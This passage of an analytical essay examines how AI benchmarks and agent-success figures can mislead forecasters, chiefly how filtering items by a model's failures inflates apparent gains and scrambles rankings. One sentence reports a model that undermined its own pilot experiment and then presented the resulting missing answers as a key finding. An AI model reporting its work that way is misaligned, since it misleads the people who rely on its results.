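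Messiness affected the rate of improvement less. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between 2023 and 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half of the suite. This is good evidence about moderately messy work, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of very messy work, because even the messier half is fairly tidy. None of the tasks involves working with other people or agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues also say that their tests could only detect large differences in trend.

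METR tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on five issues from one of its code repositories. The staff who maintained the code had already fixed these issues as part of their normal work. Outside contractors paid to fix the same issues took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

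METR's time horizons therefore compare a model with a skilled newcomer, not with someone who knows the project. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a model with a one-hour time horizon could handle issues that take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. With time horizons doubling every seven months, the forecast date for AI matching maintainers would be 16 to 29 months later. The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from only five issues at one organisation, but newcomers probably are slower than maintainers, because learning an unfamiliar codebase takes time.

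SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code. When METR timed engineers on four issues labelled as taking under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the labels were furthest off for the easiest issues. Weaker models mostly solve easy issues, so the labels make their time horizons look too short and later progress look too fast. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period.

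### Measuring what people hand to agents

Designers can avoid packaging tasks by studying the work that people already give agents in their jobs. The agent then has the real files and instructions, and the person who asked for the work can react to the result. The drawback is that the sample includes only work that users chose to give agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures of this kind. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

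An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, excluding them would have made the success rates too high. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports are not directly comparable.

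Researchers probably don't give agents many tasks they expect them to fail, so the 46% likely overstates how agents would do on all two-to-four-hour research tasks. But trying an agent takes little effort, so researchers may also give it some tasks they doubt it can do, which would reduce the overstatement.

The effect on the trend is harder to work out. Suppose that delegated tasks come in several types, where $w_k$ is the share of tasks of type $k$ and $p_k$ is the agents' success rate on that type. The overall success rate is $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$, and its change between March and October splits into two parts:

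$$\Delta S = \sum_k \bar{p}_k \, \Delta w_k + \sum_k \bar{w}_k \, \Delta p_k$$

A bar means the average of the March and October values. The sum containing $\Delta w_k$ comes from changes in what researchers delegate, and the sum containing $\Delta p_k$ comes from agents doing better on the same types of task.

Success rates vary widely by task type. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If those rates stayed fixed and 10% of all tasks shifted from writing that code to monitoring, the overall rate would rise by 5.4 points with no improvement in the agents. Producing the full 23-point rise would require 43% of all tasks to shift. A change in the mix of tasks could plausibly explain part of the rise, but only an extreme change could explain all of it.

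There are reasons to expect a bias in each direction:

- Researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of those. This makes progress look faster than it is. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions better choices about delegation as a possible explanation for the rise.
- As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder tasks. This makes progress look slower. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's Codex agent at least one task of more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026.

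The time bands remove part of the downward bias, because a user who moves from three-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks no longer affects the two-to-four-hour figure. Nothing comparable removes the upward bias. OpenAI also noted that the use of agents for monitoring runs increased markedly between January and August, and monitoring is the task type with the 79% success rate. The published doubling therefore probably overstates the improvement somewhat, although it could understate it if tasks within each band became harder.

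OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing success rates for each type of task at both dates, or by rerunning a fixed set of March's tasks with October's agents. Another option is to measure the model's share of all work, so that tasks people keep for themselves lower that share instead of dropping out of the data. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

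### A test on one organisation's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI chose 11 tasks based on its own work, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles, and gave them to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the output against the standard they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Each piece of work would still have needed revision or been discarded.

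Some failures were errors of judgement, which are difficult to test for with an automatic marker. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round included newer models, and that again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks, all from a single employer. Still, the gap suggests that two models with similar scores on standard benchmarks can differ quite a lot in the work they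 produce.

Differences in task selection and scoring help reconcile OpenAI's 46% with Epoch's zero. OpenAI's researchers picked tasks they thought worth delegating, and the published figure is a share of many tasks, each judged a success or a failure. Epoch's staff picked tasks to represent their jobs and counted a task as automated only if the work met every item on a list.

Epoch's zero is also partly a result of how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping a task because a model can do it is adversarial filtering, even if the reason was practical. Including the task would raise the average only slightly. If a model scores 65% on 11 tasks and 100% on a twelfth, its average over all 12 is 68%. But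 the headline would change much more, from "no task" to "one task in twelve".

If Epoch removes tasks as models master them, the count of tasks that models can do will stay at zero, however much of the organisation's work they take over. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping every retired task in the denominator and counting it as passed from the date a model first met the standard.

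## Calculating what filtering does to a score

How far a filter moves a score depends on how the pool's items are spread from easy to hard, and on how consistently the filtering model answers them. Take an invented pool of 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard items. The best model of the day, here the old model, solves each easy item with probability 0.95, each medium item with probability 0.5 and each hard item with probability 0.05. Its expected score on the pool is

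$$\frac{600 \times 0.95 + 300 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 0.05}{1000} = 72.5\%$$

The designer runs the old model once on every item and keeps only the items it gets wrong. On average that leaves 30 easy, 150 medium and 95 hard items, or 275 in all. The old model's recorded score on this filtered benchmark is therefore zero.

If the old model, unchanged, attempts the same 275 items a second time, and each attempt is independent of the last, it solves about 28 of the easy items, 75 of the medium ones and 5 of the hard ones, for a score of 39%.

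### Regression to the mean

The rise from 0% to 39% is an example of regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described in the nineteenth century. Results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm score, who will on average do less extremely well in the final exam without having become less able. Part of the midterm score was good luck, which doesn't carry over. The filter selected for bad luck instead. It kept the old model's failures, and about half of those on medium items would have been successes on another attempt.

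The size of the rebound follows from a short formula. An item that the model solves with probability $p$ survives the filter with probability $1-p$, and the model then solves it on the rerun with probability $p$. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$ over the pool and $V$ is its variance, then

$$\text{rerun score} = \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } (1-p)} = \bar{p} - \frac{V}{1-\bar{p}}$$

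In the example, $V$ is 0.091, so the rerun score is 0.725 − 0.331 = 0.394. If every item were equally hard for the model, $V$ would be zero and the rerun score would return to 72.5%, because the filter would have removed items at random. If the model always solved some items and never solved the others, the rerun score would be zero.

### A better model arrives

Suppose a new model solves easy, medium and hard items with probabilities 0.97, 0.7 and 0.2. The table compares it with the old model on the whole pool, on the items the old model failed once, and on the items the old model failed all five times.

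| Items | Number | Old model, rerun | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 72.5% | 81.2% | 8.7 points |
| Failed once | 275 | 39.4% | 55.7% | 16.3 points |
| Failed five times | about 87 | 9.9% | 25.4% | 15.5 points |

A chart that uses the old model's recorded score of zero shows a 56-point gain for the second row. Regression to the mean accounts for 39 of those points. The other 16 come from real improvement, but they are nearly twice the gain on the pool because the filter removed most of the easy items, on which the new model had little room to improve.

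If the two models came out a year apart, a straight line from 0% to 56% would predict a score of 111% a year after the second model. A line starting from the rerun score instead of 0% would predict 72%.

Fitting the odds of success instead of the score doesn't remove the effect of filtering. The odds multiply by 1.6 on the pool, by 1.9 on the items failed once and by 3.1 on the items failed five times. A recorded score of zero also can't be placed on an odds scale.

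So filtering lowers scores, usually makes progress look faster, and creates a false first gain unless someone reruns the filtering model. When models are weak, however, filtering can make progress look slower. Suppose the old model solves 40% of easy items, 5% of medium ones and no hard ones, and the new model solves 70%, 10% and none. The gain is 19.5 points on the pool but only 16.4 on the items that the old model failed once, because most of the improvement is on easy items, and the filter removes more of those than of the others.

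Requiring five failures cuts the false gain from 39 points to 10. Those 10 points remain because about nine medium items pass the filter by bad luck alone, and the old model solves a few of the hard items on a rerun.

This kind of selection has misled researchers before. ImageNet-v2 was an attempt to rebuild ImageNet's test set from new photographs, and image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. Its builders had matched the two sets on how often crowd workers agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object, using about ten workers per photograph. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed each photograph to 40 new workers. Agreement was now 81% for the new photographs and 85% for the originals, compared with 73% and 71% in the first measurement. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained drop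 in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6. Engstrom and colleagues compare the mistake to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that landed heads every time. Those coins look rigged, but they would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

### How large the rebound is in practice

The rebound can be large only if the model's answers vary from run to run, and how much they vary differs widely between benchmarks.

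*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 four times on 200 multiple-choice questions built around a geochemistry simulator. The model was right every time on 42 questions, wrong every time on 40, and inconsistent on the other 118. If a designer had kept only the questions the model failed in one run, it would have scored somewhere between 23% and 42% on them in another run, depending on how often it answered each of the 118 inconsistent questions correctly. Results were more consistent on *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of driving particle physics software. Ten models each attempted 28 tasks five times, and 82.5% of the 280 combinations of model and task had the same outcome in every run.

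Widely used benchmarks seem to be closer to the second case for current models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, screened several of them by running three recent OpenAI models ten times on 30 items from each. On GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval (a test of following instructions), only 7% to 27% of items had a success rate between 10% and 90% for at least one model. That limits the rebound, but less than these percentages suggest, because the rebound depends on the share of inconsistent items among the failures. Suppose a model always solves 85 of 100 items, never solves 5, and solves the other 10 half the time. The inconsistent items are a tenth of the benchmark but, on average, half of a run's failures, so the expected score when those failures are rerun is 25%.

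None of the four main models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam later scored above 8.0% on it. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes their non-zero scores to noise in their answers. Their scores rebounded only slightly, probably because several models had to fail each question and most questions were far too hard for all of them.

The scoring rule can enlarge the rebound. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counts an item as solved if any of the model's three tries is correct. Under that rule, the old model in the example would score 64% on its own 275 failures. *HumanSightBench* also excludes items that models found too easy, but it does not name the screening models or give the number of items removed, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the screening affects the published scores.

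Anyone rerunning a filtering model should use a new random seed, because reusing the old one may repeat some of the first pass's chance results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. A link appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or the same set of worked examples in the prompt.

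### Failures that are not luck

The example assumed that the old model's failures within each grade of difficulty were random, so that it had a 50% chance of solving each medium item. The failures could instead be completely stable, with the model always solving the same 150 medium items and never the other 150. Its score on the pool would be the same, but it would score zero again if rerun on the filtered benchmark.

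What the new model scores then depends on whether it shares the old model's failures:

| Old model's failures | New model's failures | Old model, rerun | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Luck | 39% | 56% |
| Same items every time | Unrelated to the old model's, within each grade | 0% | 56% |
| Same items every time | Only items that the old model also fails | 0% | 32% |

In the last row, the new model solves every item the old one did plus 87 more, so all of the gain is real. It appears as 32 points instead of 8.7 only because the 87 items are divided by 275 instead of 1,000.

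In the middle row, the new model solves 153 of the 275 items that the old model failed. But it also fails 66 of the 725 discarded items, all of which the old model solved. The true gain is 153 − 66 = 87 items, but the filtered benchmark leaves out the 66 losses. Rerunning the old model does not reveal this, because it fails the same 275 items every time, even though its failures on them aren't representative of other models with the same ability.

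Something close to this happened in an experiment by Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, who trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict what short computer programs print. The original exam had 889 programs that the untrained model had got wrong in four tries out of four. Schröder later drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the model's answers. The scores after training are averages over four separately trained versions:

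| | Exam of the model's failures | Fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| After round one | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| After round two | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After round three | 24.6% | 16.7% |

The first round looked like the biggest step on the filtered exam, but its effect on the fresh exam was indistinguishable from zero. On the fresh exam, the round-one models solved 3.8% of the programs the untrained model had missed and failed 37% of those it had solved, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A filtered exam can show only the gains. The later rounds brought real gains on both exams, though the third round's gain looked about twice as large on the filtered exam.

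Small changes to the model changed which programs it got right. When Schröder retrained the final versions on the same data with a different random seed, each pair disagreed on between 90 and 144 programs of the fresh exam, while average accuracy hardly changed. Rerunning the untrained model did not reveal this instability, since it scored only 1.3%. The test also took the model's single most likely answer, so a second run gave identical results.

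Schröder concludes that the first round's gain was largely due to selection. That seems right, but selection may not explain all of it. The gain on the filtered exam was about 12 points, compared with 3.8 on the programs in the fresh exam that the untrained model had missed. The filtered exam used fewer types of program, and the first round may have helped more with those.

New commercial models also get worse at some items while getting better at others. Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each on 100 hard olympiad mathematics problems. The average score fell from 53.0% to 48.9%. Sol was reliably better on 9% of the problems and reliably worse on 15%. A benchmark built from GPT-5.5's failures would tend to keep the first group and drop the second, so Sol could appear to have improved when it had become slightly worse overall.

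### How much models share

Models share many failures, which makes the first gain smaller and brings real cases nearer to the last row of the table of invented scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed. The false first gain may therefore be smaller for today's best models than for their predecessors.

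How much two models' failures overlap depends on the pair. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models five times on each item of ten benchmarks. They measured shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose free-form writing was most alike, judged by how well the texts compress together, and 0.086 for the least alike. A successor from the same family as the filtering model will probably share more of its failures than a rival's model will, so the rival's first score on the benchmark is likely to be more inflated.

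A forecaster needs to know how often a new model solves items that the filtering model consistently fails, compared with other items of the same difficulty. Neither study gives this exact number, and finding it requires running both models on the discarded items as well.

### Recovering the original score

Sometimes it is possible to work backwards from a filtered benchmark to the pool. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, take the average of the success curve over the difficulty distribution and write it level by level:

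$$\text{score} = \sum_h p(h)\, s(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the share of items at difficulty $h$, and $s(h)$ is the model's success rate on them. If filtering changed only $p(h)$, then $s(h)$ is the same on the filtered benchmark as on the pool, and anyone who knows the pool's $p(h)$ can recover the original score by using it to reweight $s(h)$. If filtering also changed which items appear at a given difficulty, $s(h)$ is different too, and recovering the original score requires knowing exactly how the selection changed.

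In the invented example, if failures are due to luck, the 150 medium items that survive filtering are a random sample of the 300, so the new model solves 70% of them, as it would in the full pool. Weighting its success rates on easy, medium and hard items by 60%, 30% and 10% gives 81.2%, the correct score. If failures are stable and shared, the surviving medium items are the ones the old model can never solve. The new model solves only 40% of these, 40% of the surviving easy items and 16% of the surviving hard ones. The same weights then give 38%, less than half the correct score.

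Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on standard sets of small images, measuring difficulty by the average error of many earlier models. They built harder datasets in which half the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of the images held back. They trained networks on the harder datasets, tested them on both kinds of image, and then tried to calculate the original score from the harder test alone.

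| Images and network | Score on harder set | Actual score on original set | Calculated score on original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (objects), convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR10, simpler network | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), simpler network | 57.3% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| FashionMNIST, simpler network, hard images balanced by type | 65.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |

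The first three calculated scores are within a point of the true scores. For the last row, the researchers took equal numbers of hard images from each type of clothing. This changed which images appeared at a given difficulty, and the calculated score was almost 4 points too high.

These experiments show that the arithmetic works when the condition holds. In most of them, the researchers made sure it held by picking hard images according to the errors of many models. A benchmark built from the items one model got wrong is much less likely to meet the condition, at least for that model and related models.

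Even when the condition holds, the recovered score can be imprecise. In the example, 30 surviving easy items represent the original 600, so the recovered gain averages 8.7 points but has a standard error of about 3.5 points. After five failures, almost certainly no easy items remain, so a forecaster would have to assume the easy-item success rate that receives the 60% weight.

### Two checks on a benchmark's difficulty

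Sun and colleagues propose two numbers for describing a benchmark's difficulty distribution, with item difficulties on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first number measures mismatch. It is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's difficulty distribution into the one a forecaster cares about. If $F_B(z)$ is the share of the benchmark's items with difficulty up to $z$, and $F_T(z)$ is the same share for the target, then

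$$\text{mismatch} = \int_0^1 \left| F_B(z) - F_T(z) \right| dz$$

Statisticians call this the Wasserstein distance. If the easy, medium and hard items in the example have difficulties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the target is the original pool, the 275-item benchmark has a mismatch of 0.29. By the bound that Sun and colleagues prove, a mismatch that large could distort the gap between the old and new models by up to 13 points. The actual distortion is 7.6 points (16.3 minus 8.7).

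The second number is the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the scale that contains no items. If a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement entirely, however many times anyone repeats the test. Improvement over a wider stretch will show up given enough repeats. Of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues checked, 8 had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. The largest gap was 0.217, on AMC23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems.

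MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, does badly on one check and well on the other. Its mismatch with an even spread of difficulty is 0.164, but its largest gap is only 0.058. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, does badly on both, with a mismatch of 0.148 and a largest gap of 0.165.

A forecaster cannot reliably detect a filter from either published figure. Sun and colleagues rescale difficulty separately for each benchmark, so the easiest item is near 0 even if it would be hard by any outside standard. A filtered benchmark with no easy items can therefore look evenly spread. To use the mismatch figure on a filtered benchmark, a forecaster needs the difficulties of the pool and the surviving items on a common scale, estimated from models that were not used in the filtering. Even then, recovering the original score depends on whether the surviving medium-difficulty items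 are typical of those in the pool, which the figure does not measure.

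## Comparing models on a filtered benchmark

A filtered benchmark can rank models in the wrong order, because a model's score depends on how many failures it shares with the filtering model as well as on how many it has in total. If the filter lowered every model's score by the same amount, the scores would be too low but the order would still be right.

Suppose a filtering model fails 200 items in a pool of 1,000, and those 200 become the benchmark. Two other models attempt the whole pool:

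| | Failures in the pool | Failures shared with the filter | Score on the pool | Score on the filtered benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 | 130 | 84% | 35% |
| Model B | 200 | 80 | 80% | 60% |

Model A is better overall, but model B scores much higher on the filtered benchmark. The benchmark excludes items that the filtering model solved, and B failed 120 of those.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) warns that comparing models on an adversarially filtered benchmark rewards those that are "different without being better". A developer could raise a new model's rank by not training it on the filtering model's data, so that it makes different mistakes. The paper also points out that filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the filtering model has mastered, even if the task requires that skill.

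### Eighteen filters and eighteen models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Jason Phang and colleagues measured how much the ranking of models depends on the filter. They used 18 language models of BERT's generation, from a miniature BERT to large versions of its successor DeBERTa. They ran AFLite (the filter behind WinoGrande) on the test questions of four existing benchmarks, once with each model, and then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. Of the benchmarks, MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

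Stronger filters generally led to lower scores. Most models got 80% to 90% of MNLI right before filtering. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, no model got more than 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the two commonsense tests fell less.

The models' ranking changed with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the ranking. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. A model did especially badly when the filter used the same pretrained model it did (the general-purpose model that researchers then adapt to a task). In those cases, every model dropped several places except the weakest, which stayed last.

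Part of the reordering is probably noise. With the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so neighbours in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. On a test of 1,000 items, two equally good models at that level typically differ by about 2 points by chance. The original order was also uncertain, because the top six models were within 1.2 points of each other on the full MNLI. On Cosmos QA, where the top six were spread over 11 points, the order changed less.

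Noise can't explain why models did so badly on data filtered with the same model, because it would have raised some of their scores. Phang and colleagues also trained the tested copy of each model separately from the copy that did the filtering. The failures the two copies share therefore seem to come from the pretrained model.

They found signs of the same problem in benchmarks that people had written against a live model. On the two rounds of Adversarial NLI that used RoBERTa-Large as the filter, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, most other models scored about at chance, and the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance. On AdversarialQA, the better models did relatively well even on questions written against stronger filters. This evidence is weaker, since only two of the tested models had served as filters for these benchmarks.

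### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. Classifiers that were less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs scored close to the 0.5% expected by chance on ImageNet-A. Among the more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The plot therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Both axes already use a log-odds scale, so converting accuracy to log-odds does not remove the bend.

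Scores often follow a much simpler pattern on test sets that weren't built from models' failures. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted 219 classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-v2 against their accuracy on ImageNet, with similarly rescaled axes, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line ($R^2$ = 0.996). In their mathematical model, the line is straight only if the new data are independent of the models under test, and someone who knows the models can choose data that break the pattern. Scores on unfiltered tests can be irregular too. Classifiers that all scored 95% at detecting tumours in tissue from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on tissue from an unfamiliar one.

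Accuracy on ImageNet can rise steadily through the bend. On the left side, better classifiers make no progress on ImageNet-A, while on the right side, a 40-point gain on ImageNet-A corresponds to a gain of 5 points or less on ImageNet. Forecasters therefore can't infer from the left side alone that the whole approach has stalled, or from the right side alone that there has been a breakthrough in handling difficult images.

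Comparisons between two models have the same problem. Two models on the left of the curve can both score about zero even if one is much more capable, and on the right a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in score. Designers usually filter with the best models available, so when a benchmark comes out, nearly all existing models are on the left or at the bend.

### Bowman's objection

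Samuel Bowman, who worked on both the study with Phang and the paper with Dahl, thinks a set of one system's failures shouldn't be used as a benchmark at all. In his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he calls the method "unfixably broken" for that purpose, though he considers it promising for collecting training data and analysing how models behave.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that absolute scores on tests built from a system's mistakes are meaningless as measures of capability. If a system makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same can be done to a person. The answer key in many language datasets is the majority opinion of several annotators, and a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority for good reason. A test made up of those disagreements would give the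 careful reader 0% for reading comprehension.

The talk's claims about relative scores rely on Phang and colleagues' results. Models similar to the one used for filtering rank too low for reasons unrelated to ability. Bowman calls this a ranking artifact.

Bowman is right about low scores, but high scores are more informative. A later model that solves 90% of the items can solve items of that kind, however they were chosen. It may still do worse on the discarded items.

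Bowman worries that low scores on filtered tests encourage what he calls underclaiming, implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are. He found papers that cited results on Adversarial NLI without saying how its items had been selected. One used those results to support the claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

Another source of underclaiming is research on outdated models. Bowman randomly sampled ten of the papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. A filtered benchmark can combine both problems if people keep quoting the launch scores of the models used to filter it. Bowman argues that underclaiming makes researchers less credible to people who can see that the systems work, and leaves society less prepared for more capable ones. He suggests that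 anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

### Removing shortcuts

One defence of filtering, which Bowman and Dahl accept, is that it can remove items that models can solve without the skill being tested. There is good evidence that this helps when designers look for the shortcut itself. The questions in VSI-Bench are about the sizes and positions of objects in videos, and a model can guess many of the answers without watching. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed 54% of the questions using hand-written rules about the answers, such as whether an object was close to the average size for its type. The gap between a model's scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7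 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the average gap at 12.4.

Those rules weren't based on any model's failures. A filter based on failures removes the items a model solved, whether it used a shortcut or the intended skill.

Designers can also filter out shortcuts by testing whether a model can answer with the question hidden, but that catches only the shortcuts that the filtering model can find. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times, given only the options in random order, and Ovcharov dropped the questions it got right at least five times. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20% on the 8,128 that remained, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%.

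The filter did find real shortcuts, because 11 of 12 other models also scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the dropped questions with the question hidden. But the shortcuts it missed help the strongest models most. Ovcharov thinks these models recognise which option reads like real law. Doing so presumably takes some legal knowledge, so it is at least partly related to what the exam tests.

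The same data show that rankings still depend on the filter in 2026. The filter badly distorted the comparison it was based on, in which the question was hidden. Haiku narrowly came first of 13 models on the dropped questions and last on the ones that remained. The filter hardly affected Haiku's place in the normal exam, where the models could see the question. Haiku came fourth there on a sample of the dropped questions and fifth on a sample of the rest.

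### Using several filtering models

Phang and colleagues suggest that a varied group of filtering models might spread the bias, though they didn't test this. Adding models doesn't dilute the bias if an item is kept only when every model fails it, because each model has then failed every remaining item. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam were kept only if all of its main filtering models, including OpenAI's o1, answered them incorrectly. The filter therefore probably accounts for part of o3-mini's lead over o1 when the test came out.

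Filtering by the average score of several models changes rankings less. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) started with 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that test models on images. It removed items that five models could often answer without the image, items on which 12 models from five companies averaged over 90%, and items with faults such as wrong answer keys. This left 7,262 items. The average score of 27 models fell by 20 points, but the top three stayed the same and 21 models moved by at most one place.

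The five models that had attempted the items without images showed no consistent penalty. Two fell in the ranking, two rose and one stayed where it was. But even when the overall ranking barely changes, the comparison between two particular models can change in ways that matter. GPT-5 went from 0.4 points ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 4.3 points behind. The 27 models also varied widely in ability, so their overall order was more likely to be preserved than the order of a few closely matched models would be.

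*APEX-Accounting* (2026) also uses an average, but keeps only the hardest groups of tasks. Leading models did too well on its 599 candidate tasks for the scores to separate them, so it kept the ten groups with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This should spread any penalty across three companies' models, but a fourth company's model may still have an advantage over all three.

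Designers can check for this by repeating the selection without one of the filtering models. *FlavourBench* (2026), a set of cooking tasks, reports such a check for Claude Fable 5, the model that most constrained the choice of tasks. Without Fable 5, 71% of the tasks stayed in the benchmark, the leading model was the same, and 93% of pairs among the other 26 models kept their order (about 23 of the 325 pairs switched). FlavourBench selects tasks for validity, not difficulty, so a benchmark built from models' failures might do worse on this check.

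### Telling the best models apart

Another defence of filtering is that a saturated benchmark can't rank the best models, so a biased ranking is better than none. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on 27 of 57 exam subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models tested were statistically tied for a place in the top three.

Harder questions do help with this. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes a twentieth of the errors, but by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting the smaller change takes about 12 times as many items. (Bowman and Dahl's own rough figure is a hundred times.)

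Removing easy questions from an existing test doesn't have the same benefit as adding hard ones. Suppose two models solve the same 90 questions out of 100, and of the remaining ten, one model solves seven and the other solves four. Their scores are 97% and 94%. Without the 90 easy questions, their scores are 70% and 40%. The gap is ten times as large, but the evidence is still a difference of three questions. Yuan and colleagues report that their filtering improved discrimination between models by 78%, but their measure divides the spread of scores by the average score, which fell by about a third. The gap between the five best and five worst models grew by only 20%.

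The case for filtering is therefore strongest when it guides the writing of new, difficult questions and when neither model being compared is a filtering model or closely related to one. Even then, the ranking applies only to that mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix without filtering, by sampling questions in different ways. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and about 5 points in Korean, and more than half of the comparisons between sampling methods showed a significant change in a model's rank.

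## Why scores fall and then jump on a new version

When designers replace a benchmark with a harder version, the best published score usually drops, and it often then rises faster than it had been rising on the old version. Neither change says much about the models until someone runs an old model on the new version. If $O$ is the old model and $N$ the new one, the change in the published score splits into two parts:

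$$S_{\text{new}}(N) - S_{\text{old}}(O) = \big[S_{\text{new}}(O) - S_{\text{old}}(O)\big] + \big[S_{\text{new}}(N) - S_{\text{new}}(O)\big]$$

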